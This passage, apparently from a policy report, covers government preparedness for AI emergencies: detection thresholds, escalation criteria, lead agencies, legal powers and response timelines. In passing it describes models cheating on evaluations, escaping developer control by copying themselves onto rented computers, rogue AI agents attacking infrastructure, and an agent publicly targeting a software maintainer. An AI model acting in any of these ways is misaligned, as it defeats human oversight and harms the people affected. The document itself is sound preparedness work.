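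Whether two in three is good enough depends on which response the flag triggers. If a response prevents harm only when the model is past the threshold, it is worthwhile on average when that harm is more than 1.5 times the cost of responding. At 15%, the harm would have to be about 6.5 times the cost. A phone call to the developer would easily meet either condition, but forcing thousands of businesses to stop using a model might not.

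A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose officials run one with the same accuracy and independent errors on the 135 flagged models. It would flag 81 of the 90 dangerous models and about two of the 45 others, so about 97% of the models flagged twice would be dangerous. But officials who waited for both flags before responding would miss 19 dangerous models instead of 10. And if a model can cheat on both tests in the same way, the second result adds much less than this calculation suggests.

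### Deciding when an incident is serious enough

After an incident, officials know that something has happened, but they still have to decide whether it needs a wider response. Gomez and colleagues drew on rules from public health, finance, nuclear safety and other fields to design a sequence of eight criteria for AI incidents:

1. **Causation.** Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident are the assessors?
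2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as they often do for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model give help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the model?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
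5. **Harm.** Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. **Spread across borders.** Does containment need international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Has a narrowly avoided incident exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Assessors escalate an incident if it meets the third criterion, or if it causes severe harm and spreads across borders. If it meets neither condition but reveals a wider risk, they issue an alert, which calls for shared information or practical support. Otherwise they discard it. "Discard" means only that no international response is needed, so a national government could discard an incident that is still an emergency at home.

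Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Cyber-espionage by state-linked hackers using Claude Code; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian-funded influence campaign; the seeding of AI training data with propaganda |
| Alert (2) | A database exposed by a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
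| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents with a clear link to AI, such as the cyber-espionage case, and less well for harm that builds up gradually. At its peak, for example, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might score only level 2 or 3, so assessors could escalate the case only by treating the images as one pattern.

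The scoring is not entirely convincing. Gomez and colleagues report that the deepfakes and the chatbot harms both passed the severity test once assessors had combined the individual cases, but that neither reached level 4 in any category of harm, although both scored level 3 in several. The scheme has no rule for adding up scores across categories, so the decision to escalate seems to have rested on judgement.

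The sample was small, and the people who designed the criteria also applied them. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might reach different answers and propose tabletop exercises as a further check. Their results show where the criteria are hard to apply but not how often those criteria would raise a false alarm.

The criticism of existing laws is better supported because it rests on their wording. Most reporting duties begin only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for instance, the theft of a model's weights does not count as a critical safety incident until it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer might see the theft at once and never learn about the damage. Reporting deadlines are of little use if they start running so late. The World Health Organization avoids this problem by requiring countries to notify it of even a single case of diseases such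 as smallpox. The third criterion copies that approach, and a government could do the same in a register.

Some harms occur continuously, so a trigger that fires whenever they exist would never switch off. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest adopting the approach of banks, which track their normal losses from fraud and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal rise in the rate or severity of harm. Officials could not set it until developers agreed on definitions and shared continuous data, which developers have little incentive to do voluntarily.

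Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaign, not AI companies monitoring their own systems. Officials who can receive reports only from developers would miss similar cases, even if developers shared more data.

### The US test for covered frontier models

The main official trigger in the United States comes from Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). President Trump signed it on 2 June and gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of testing AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is advanced enough to be a "covered frontier model", but must consult other officials.

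Developers that choose to take part may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to select those partners. The order does not allow this section to be used to create a mandatory licence. In register terms, the trigger has a named decision-maker and a measurable condition, but it starts early access rather than emergency action.

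Officials finished the framework by the August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and thresholds were classified and that the framework was unclassified but would stay unpublished. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Testing remained voluntary in mid-November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

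Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she points out that many security staff at companies running critical infrastructure would not know the results either. A government would need to warn these staff, among others.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, offers a reasonable compromise based on export controls. For decades, American officials have published simple screening thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods secret. They could do the same for AI by publishing the level of computing power or cyber ability that prompts a review. Other agencies and allied governments could then plan around the threshold without seeing the assessment methods.

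The test also has large gaps. It covers cyber abilities but not, for example, help with biological weapons. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that people familiar with the plans told Politico the vetting would cover only the top American models. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said Chinese developers had no reason to seek the US government's favour by cooperating. An unexpected capability in a cheap or foreign model might therefore not set off the trigger.

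Outsiders also have less independent evidence. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), by November CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

### The EU scientific panel's alerts

The EU relies on expert judgement more than on a single test. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. These conditions include the computing-power presumption.

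The Commission appointed 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Their power to issue alerts took effect on 2 August. It is not clear whether they have used it.

An alert needs a simple majority of the panel and does not oblige the Commission to act. The Commission may respond by demanding information from the developer, evaluating the model and requesting safety measures. It may also designate the model as having systemic risk, which brings further duties for the developer.

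"Reason to suspect" is a low enough standard for experts to act on incomplete evidence, and the criteria are public. Getting the evidence may be the harder part. A request for a developer's documents needs the support of at least a third of the experts, and the AI Office can refuse it. The panel could therefore lack the data to confirm a suspicion, although it can issue an alert without confirmation.

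### Whether disputes over thresholds would block action

All this gives some support to the objection that thresholds cause paralysis. If experts disagree about where the line should be, or whether a model has crossed it, officials may wait for agreement that never comes. A company could also justify doing nothing by pointing out that its model scored just below a formal threshold.

The events of June 2026 suggest that a government can act quickly without an agreed threshold, though in this case the argument about what should count as dangerous came after the government had acted. Ten days after Trump signed the order, and weeks before the classified test was due, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* links this partly to a disagreement over a possible security flaw in Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier.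 The models were unavailable for 19 days, according to De Mooy. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but argues that the lack of public rules leaves room for favouritism and retaliation.

Graded alerts would reduce the cost of disagreement. Officials can begin with cheap, reversible steps on weak evidence and require more before taking drastic ones. An illustrative version might look like this:

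| Level | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | One test or credible warning suggests danger | Obtain the developer's data and repeat the test |
| Alert | An independent test or an incident supports the first warning | Warn likely targets and ask the developer to delay release |
| Emergency | Experts confirm the danger, or an event on an agreed list occurs, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights | Use legal powers to restrict the model |

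In the earlier calculation, a single flag was right two times in three, which is more than enough to justify a watch. Two independent flags were right 97% of the time, which would justify a much stronger response. Experts would still disagree about the boundaries between levels, but they should be able to decide whether to repeat a test more quickly than whether to shut down a company's main product.

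Another solution is to let a trigger fire when nobody can rule out the danger. OpenAI used similar language in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's critical level for cyber abilities. This approach puts the burden of proof on those who believe a model is safe. It would have resolved the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, since the upper end of METR's interval was above 24 hours.

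But such a trigger might fire for every new model, because evaluators will be able to rule out less and less as models outgrow the available tests. Officials may then start ignoring the warnings. The trigger is best suited to the watch level, where a false alarm does little harm, and it should expire unless someone renews it with new evidence.

Planners also have to decide what happens if experts still disagree at the deadline. Under the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November 2026, the NSA would have 30 days to review a covered model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This would protect companies from endless delay, but it would also allow a release while the dispute was unresolved. A register could use the opposite default for the cheapest measures, and officials would keep monitoring the model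 and preparing likely targets until the experts agreed that it was safe to stop.

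## Who would lead, and with what legal powers

When an AI event sets off a trigger, several bodies may have a good claim to lead the response. If criminals used an American company's model to break into British hospitals and payment systems, the National Cyber Security Centre would see a cyber attack, the health department a threat to patients, and the Treasury a danger to the financial system. The Foreign Office would need to speak to the US government because the developer is American, and the science department would want to know what else the model could do.

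Planners name a lead owner in advance so that officials don't spend the first day arguing about who is in charge. The choice is provisional because the event may differ from the scenario. For example, the energy department might be leading the response to a power cut when officials discover that it was caused by an AI model its developer can no longer control. An entry should therefore also state who can change the lead and on what grounds.

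The obvious lead agency can also change within months. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, notes that the Treasury Department had very little to do with AI policy six months before June 2026. A register written in January 2026 would probably have left it out. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the heads of the largest banks, and by June his department had a leading role in the president's executive order. Horizon expects other agencies to become prominent if the next shock is in biology.

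### Policy lead, technical adviser and crisis coordinator

The word "lead" can refer to three different jobs:

- The **policy lead** decides what the government should do, or recommends it to ministers, and answers for the result.
- The **technical adviser** works out what the AI model can do and how certain the evidence is.
- The **crisis coordinator** makes sure that every department is working from the same facts, settles disputes between them and checks that they have done what they agreed to do.

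One body could do all three, but there are good reasons to separate them. If the technical adviser also makes the decision, others may suspect that it has fitted the evidence to the policy. A coordinator has to get powerful departments to cooperate, which a small testing institute may struggle to do.

The American government separated risk assessment from the decision to act when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. According to S&P Global, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau said that the decision followed a risk evaluation and that CAISI was responsible for such evaluations. Just Security reported that the government had not published the order or its reasons, so outsiders could not check how closely the decision followed the evidence.

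### Britain

Britain assigns each major risk to a lead government department, which plans for it and runs the response. In a serious emergency, ministers and officials meet in COBR, the government's crisis committee, and the Cabinet Office coordinates. The science department is responsible for AI policy and includes AISI, so it would naturally lead, with AISI advising and the Cabinet Office coordinating.

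The system assigns lead departments to acute risks, and AI is not classed as one, so the lead would probably depend on the type of damage. The health department would lead on an attack on hospitals, but if AISI found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, no department would be the obvious lead.

AISI also has limited power. It is a research body, not a regulator, so it depends on developers for early access to their models and cannot order them to delay a release.

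Ministers could choose a lead department at the first COBR meeting, so not having published a choice may delay the response by only a few hours. The greater harm comes beforehand, because a department that doesn't expect to lead has little reason to write the plan, identify the legal powers or get to know the people at the AI companies.

### The United States

American responsibilities are spread across many more bodies. The table draws on the White House order, Horizon's guide and reporting by the Associated Press.

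| Body | What it does | Main weakness as a lead |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, NIST's evaluation centre | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers | Has about $10 million a year and no permanent leader |
| NSA | Decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | Its remit under the order is cyber abilities, and it works largely in secret |
| CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency | Protects federal networks and coordinates security across 16 infrastructure sectors | Lost about a third of its staff in a year |
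| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes fixes | Is new to AI policy |
| Commerce's export-control bureau | Restricts foreign access to technology | Relies on others for technical assessment |

The order makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for the system for testing models before release, while NIST is only consulted. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves the roles and resources for some of this technical work unclear. The order also relies on existing budgets, and it does not assign anyone to run the response to an AI emergency.

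The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, could coordinate the government's response. Trump had recently told officials to call AI "super intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of three vice chairs, is building a system through which AI companies would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

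The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification. But according to a White House account, they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says that the charter proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to report. It also quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who objects that the initiative lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

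Clayton has already acted somewhat like a crisis coordinator. After Anthropic's AI agents submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, he said "we immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations and fix their systems (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). A senior official with the president's backing can get a company's attention without a new law. But a register needs an owner who will still be in the role in March, and the task force's published job is to produce recommendations.

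The Justice Department has solved a small part of the problem with its own task force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group and will keep prosecutors from interfering with one another's cases. Every department named in a register entry needs a similar contact.

AI companies don't yet have a single place to report incidents. Voluntary guidance from October sends AI-specific reports to CAISSI and the NSA, while legally required cyber reports go to CISA (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). Michael's system could simplify reporting if it replaces the other routes, or it could add another one.

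### Australia and China

Australia's national crisis management framework names a lead minister and a coordinating agency in advance for different types of hazard, much as a register's lead field would. The National Emergency Management Agency helps to coordinate across government. As in Britain, however, officials have to classify an event before they know who leads the response. If an AI model caused a cyber attack and a medical emergency at once, more than one minister or agency could plausibly lead under the framework.

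China has gone further in recognising AI as a possible cause of national emergencies. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

1. Prevention and preparedness
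2. Monitoring and early warning
3. Response and rescue
4. Recovery and reconstruction

A national standards committee has applied the same phases to generative AI, in guidance that sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. But the guidance is mainly for companies that provide AI services. Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its mechanisms for preparing for an AI catastrophe are still underdeveloped. Compulsory assessments apply to services for the public, so a dangerous model that a company uses only internally might escape them.

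Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to safeguards. They say they are more interested in preventing emergencies than in responding to them, so their proposals cover the first two phases. They don't identify which ministry would take charge in the third phase if an AI system escaped its developer's control.

### Should an AI safety institute lead?

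CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends making CAISI both the US government's centre of technical expertise and its lead agency for AI risks. The think tank argues that a handful of companies hold most of the expertise while the government is trying to catch up. It also recommends that the White House science office and the National Security Council jointly lead a new working group on AI and national security, and that officials prepare contingency plans for particular scenarios.

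The working group matters because CAISI would struggle to direct larger agencies alone. Events since then have made the proposal harder to carry out. According to the Associated Press, the centre's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director was fired within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Former officials said the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some observers think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear the White House will alter or suppress its findings.

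For now, CAISSI is better suited to giving technical advice than to leading policy. It could advise under any of the larger agencies if it had enough staff and could give its findings directly to all of them.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, proposes that governments give AI safety institutes formal roles in crisis response before a crisis occurs. These institutes already test models together and have agreements with leading developers that other public bodies lack. The paper also proposes rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries, like those the World Health Organization assembles during outbreaks.

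Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyber attack and COVID-19 that governments respond better when they can use existing institutions and expertise. Three very different crises are not enough to show how much this helped, and the paper deals more with the international rules that might follow a crisis than with its first days. The conclusion is still plausible, because a government could not hire and train a team of model evaluators within hours.

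A crisis mandate need not include the power to shut a model down. The National Cyber Security Centre has a central role in responding to British cyber incidents without being a regulator. If AISI could ban products, developers might become more careful about what they voluntarily showed it. AISI could instead have a seat at COBR, a right to the developer's data and a duty to give ministers its assessment, while a government department made the decisions.

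### Exchanging plans before a crisis

Naming one lead doesn't guarantee that everyone else will act when the lead expects them to. Consider three plans for the model that copies itself onto rented computers:

- The developer will ask the cloud provider to shut down the copies once the government confirms that this is lawful.
- The cloud provider will shut them down once it receives a government order.
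- The government will issue an order once the developer and the provider agree on which computers to switch off.

Each plan looks reasonable, but together they could leave everyone waiting for someone else.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to expose problems like this. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file if-then plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts.

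Mengesha supports the idea with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much the fund needed, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Mengesha thinks uncertainty about other people's responses undermines cooperation on AI safety in the same way. The comparison is only partial, because exchanging plans would tell companies what others intend to do but not where the danger begins.

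Companies also have reasons not to take part, since vague plans leave them more freedom and a stronger position in negotiations with regulators. Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose by failing to act when their own triggers were met. These bonds would be difficult to enforce because a company could easily dispute whether it had crossed a threshold, as METR's three different results for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

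The registry could restrict access to the plans, which would reduce the risk of helping attackers. Mengesha suggests that openness between organisations might improve coordination even without legal commitments. A government could test this on a small scale by asking one developer, one cloud provider and one agency to exchange plans for a single scenario.

### Information and people

A lead owner first needs to know what the developer knows. At the federal level in the United States, this depends largely on developers cooperating voluntarily, but some states require them to report incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. These reports go to state authorities, so a federal lead would need an arrangement to receive them immediately.

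CNAS recommends preparing a plan now for compulsory information-sharing and testing, in case voluntary methods prove inadequate. It also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, who could alert officials when a company does not. Voluntary sharing needs legal support too. In July, the law firm K&L Gates warned in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), its note on the Treasury clearinghouse, that the main legal protections for companies sharing cyber information were authorised only until 30 September 2026.

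The lead also needs people who can understand the information. Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security tells the federal personnel office to create a reserve of vetted outside experts whom the government can call on. Another programme, Tech Force, brings technologists into government for limited periods. Horizon, which recruits for similar posts, has an interest in emphasising the shortage of such people, but CISA's staff losses and the turnover at CAISSI suggest the shortage is real.

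Before a crisis, officials need to arrange security clearances, contracts and access to secure computers for the experts on their list, and find out who could leave work the same day. Many of the best-qualified experts will work for AI companies. An expert on a model's weaknesses may work for its developer, or for a competitor that would benefit from a shutdown. The government should therefore record these interests in advance and list enough experts to replace anyone with a conflict.

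### Legal power over developers and computing providers

The June order shows what can happen when a government has no law designed for the purpose. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

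Just Security identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets officials tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls against access to an AI model unprecedented.

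Lawyers disagree about whether the order was valid. Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog is more doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Under export rules, that depends partly on whether a company has "released" technology to a foreigner, and the department itself has said that potential access is not a release.

Export controls were fast, but they fit the problem badly. They distinguish users by nationality, but a model can be just as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal. They would also do little about copies of a model that had already escaped onto rented computers. To deal with those copies, the lead would need to order the cloud provider to preserve evidence, isolate the affected machines and, if necessary, switch them off. If the machines were abroad, it would need another government's help.

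A register entry should list the exact legal power for each action, the official who can use it and the company that must obey. Listing only "existing powers" is not enough if lawyers will spend the first week of a crisis arguing about what those powers cover.

### Emergency powers agreed in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to create emergency powers over AI that take effect automatically under predefined conditions, with transparency and limits enforced by the courts. These powers would let officials demand data quickly, temporarily restrict AI systems and activate international channels.

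The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that emergency powers should have objective triggers and limits on their scope and duration. It is concerned that a government will declare an emergency when it merely wants more control, or keep its powers after the danger has passed.

Both positions require someone to write the trigger down before the crisis. It is harder to agree on how much discretion officials should have. People can dispute an evaluation's scoring rule, even if the score may look objective. Physical events are easier to verify, such as the theft of a model's weights or the discovery of an unauthorised copy on a cloud provider's computers. But a law that accepted only such events as triggers would prevent officials from acting on a convincing warning.

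Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 shows how to limit a broad emergency power. Ministers can make temporary regulations if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, the need is urgent, and existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The act could probably cover an AI-enabled attack that was shutting down the power grid. It would be much harder to use after an alarming test of an unreleased model, because ministers would have to show that an emergency was about to occur.

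A government could fill that gap by applying the idea of graded alerts to legal powers, with a limit on each one. For example:

| Power | Trigger | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Demand test results and logs from a developer | A credible warning, confirmed in writing by the technical adviser | Only data about the model in question |
| Delay a release or restrict a model's use | An independent test confirms the danger, or someone steals the weights | Seven days, unless a court approves an extension |
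| Isolate computers at a cloud provider | Evidence that an unauthorised copy is running on them | Only the affected computers, with a court review within 72 hours |

Officials would still use their judgement under these rules, but they would have to explain it to a court while the restriction was in force. Under a seven-day limit, the Commerce Department would have had to justify its 19-day restriction on Anthropic's models to a judge at least twice.

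## Actions for the first 24 hours and the first week

Even a lead owner with clear legal powers has to decide what to do first, usually with incomplete information, and some early mistakes can't be undone. For example, if a hospital wipes an infected server before anyone copies its logs, investigators may never find out what the AI model did there.

In a register entry, the first 24 hours start when the government receives a report of the event. This may be long after the event itself, because a developer with 24 hours to notify officials can take the full day to do so. An entry should therefore record both when the event occurred and when the government received the report.

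The two sequences below are illustrative. They assume a serious warning that nobody outside the developer has confirmed.

### The first day

| Step | Finish by | Decision that ends the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm receipt | Hour 1 | Is the report credible enough to act on, and which register entry fits it? |
| 2. Preserve evidence | Hour 3 | Is the evidence safe enough for people to start changing the affected systems? |
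| 3. Verify the claim independently | Hour 10 | Does the technical adviser consider the claim false, plausible or confirmed? |
| 4. Convene the lead and advisers | Hour 12 | Who leads, and which alert level applies? |
| 5. Warn those exposed | Hour 16 | Who needs to know now, and in how much detail? |
| 6. Consider a restriction | Hour 24 | Seek one, do without one, or decide again at a stated time? |

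As with graded alerts, officials start with reversible steps that take few resources before moving to those that take more. The steps can overlap, and each has a deadline so that officials don't wait for certainty before starting the next.

In 2026, CISA, the American cyber defence agency, failed to confirm receipt of warnings that a security researcher had found keys to its own cloud systems in a public code repository. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), nine notification emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem when a reporter asked about it. The agency admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined" and that it had lost time writing a playbook during the incident. CISA and its allies now advise software suppliers to acknowledge reports within two or three business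 days, which would be far too slow for an AI emergency. A duty officer could instead phone the sender back on a number already on file, which would also help to expose hoaxes.

Officials should preserve evidence next because it may be impossible to recreate. Participants in a NIST workshop pointed out that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce (ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). Officials should ask the developer, cloud providers and victims to keep their records. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. If the developer takes months to notify them, the logs may already be gone.

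Suppose the developer reports that an unreleased model broke into a test copy of a widely used hospital record system. To verify this, AISI would read the transcript, check that nobody had given the model a password or a hint, and rerun a few attempts on the same version. These checks would catch an obvious mistake. After a real attack, officials would also compare the developer's logs with the victims' logs to find out who or what was responsible. In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing the US president's senior security advisers faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

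A government can verify information independently only if it has arranged access beforehand. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that governments in the simulated crises relied on whatever information the developer chose to share. Acting without verification also has risks. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that cannot see how far an incident has spread may suspend more of their systems than they need to.

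The lead and advisers meet after this first check so they can discuss an assessment rather than a rumour. The technical adviser should give them a short note that separates observations from inferences and includes any disagreement between experts. If the check isn't finished by hour 12, they meet anyway and treat the claim as plausible.

Warnings come before restrictions because they are quicker to issue and still help if the restrictions fail. In the hospital example, the software's maker needs the technical details to write a fix, while hospitals only need to know which systems to isolate or watch. Publishing the method of attack would help criminals. After a real intrusion, a warning should also tell victims to cancel any passwords and access rights that the AI used, since the developer can cancel only those it controls.

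A restriction comes last because it costs the most, needs a legal basis and may reveal to attackers that the government has found something. Officials should first ask what the developer will do voluntarily. They gain little from issuing an order on the first day if the launch is a month away and the company agrees to postpone it, but they would need one that night if the launch was the next morning and the company refused.

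A day may be too long to wait. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports warnings from the same workshop that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can react. A better meeting schedule can't fix that, so when harm is already occurring, the duty officer should be able to warn victims without waiting for step 4, and the developer should immediately stop the affected AI systems and cut off their access. The government can authorise both in advance, because a few unnecessary warnings or short interruptions are easy to reverse.

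### The first week

| Action | When | Decision that ends the action |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the evaluation | Days 2–4 | Should the alert level rise, fall or stay the same? |
| Test other models | Days 2–5 | Is the danger confined to one model? |
| Protect exposed sectors | Days 2–7 | Which organisations can't fix the problem in time and need temporary protection? |
| Brief allies and parliament | From day 2 | What can the government share, and with whom? |
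| Set conditions for standing down | By day 7 | What must happen before each measure ends, and who will confirm it? |

Officials repeat the evaluation first because the result affects everything else they do that week. On the first day, AISI might have had time for only ten attempts. If the model succeeded once, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be about 0.3% to 45%. Ten successes in 100 attempts would narrow that to about 5% to 18%. Even a 10% success rate is dangerous if an attacker can keep trying, since 20 independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. A second team should also try different instructions and tools, because the first team may have missed what the model can do with better ones.

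Running the same test on other models shows the government how much a restriction would achieve. If a model that anyone can download breaks into the hospital software just as often, delaying the new model gives hospitals almost no extra time, and the effort should go into fixing the software. If no other model comes close, a delay could give hospitals months to prepare. Officials should run the test themselves where possible, since sending it to several competing companies spreads the details of the attack.

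Protecting a sector usually takes longer than warning it. CISA found that replacing its exposed keys took longer than expected because its systems were complex and connected to those of federal and industry partners. Officials should therefore ask each hospital whether it received the warning and when it will finish installing the fix. By the end of the week, they will know which hospitals need outside help or should temporarily disconnect the software.

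The lead may also have to coordinate work far outside cyber security. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) lists guiding questions for governments about action through companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. Going through such a list once during the first week would help officials notice anything they had forgotten.

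Allies need a briefing because the developer, the computers and the victims may be in different countries. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues found that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. A government could avoid part of this delay by sending allies the technical facts on day 2, before negotiating a joint position. Parliament needs to know which powers ministers have used, on what evidence, and when those powers expire. Members who can't see all the secret evidence could hear it in a closed committee.

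Officials should set the conditions for standing down while they still remember why they imposed each measure. Later, whoever lifts a restriction risks being blamed for what happens next, so leaving it in place will look safer. In the hospital example, the conditions might be that 95% of hospitals have installed the fix and that the developer's new safeguards have passed an independent test. The model will still be able to hack, so waiting for it to lose that ability would mean never standing down.

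### Unreleased, released and open-weight models

In the hospital example, only the developer could use the model. The same discovery would call for different priorities if the public already had access. An open-weight model is the hardest case because anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall the copies.

| | Unreleased model | Released through the developer's service | Open-weight model |
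|---|---|---|---|
| Most urgent question | Is the result real, and are the weights secure? | Is anyone already using the model this way? | Who is most exposed to an attack? |
| Where the evidence is | The developer's test records | The developer's test and customer records | Victims' systems and whatever hosting companies have kept |
| Who needs a warning | A few organisations, in confidence | Likely targets, and customers who may lose access | All likely targets, quickly |
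| What a restriction can do | Delay release and limit use inside the company | Block a function, check customers' identities or suspend the model | Slow further downloads |
| When to stand down | Defences are ready before release | Safeguards work and misuse has fallen | Defences are in place, with monitoring for as long as people use the model |

An unreleased model gives officials the most time, but it may still cause harm if the developer's staff use it as an agent that takes actions on its own, such as running code. Confidentiality also matters more, because a leak about the model could encourage thieves to try to steal the weights before the developer has secured them.

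If the model has already been released, officials should look for misuse while they verify the ability. The developer can search its records for customers who tried something similar, and may find that attacks started weeks earlier. It can also withdraw one dangerous function without shutting down the whole service, so officials should ask about this option before considering a full suspension.

Verification is easiest for an open-weight model, because AISI can download it and start testing without anyone's permission. Detection is harder, because people can use and modify such models with little oversight, as Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) point out in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Officials should issue the warning before working on a restriction, because existing copies would still work even if websites were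 asked to remove the files.

### What American agencies ask of developers

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance for developers that train and test advanced AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

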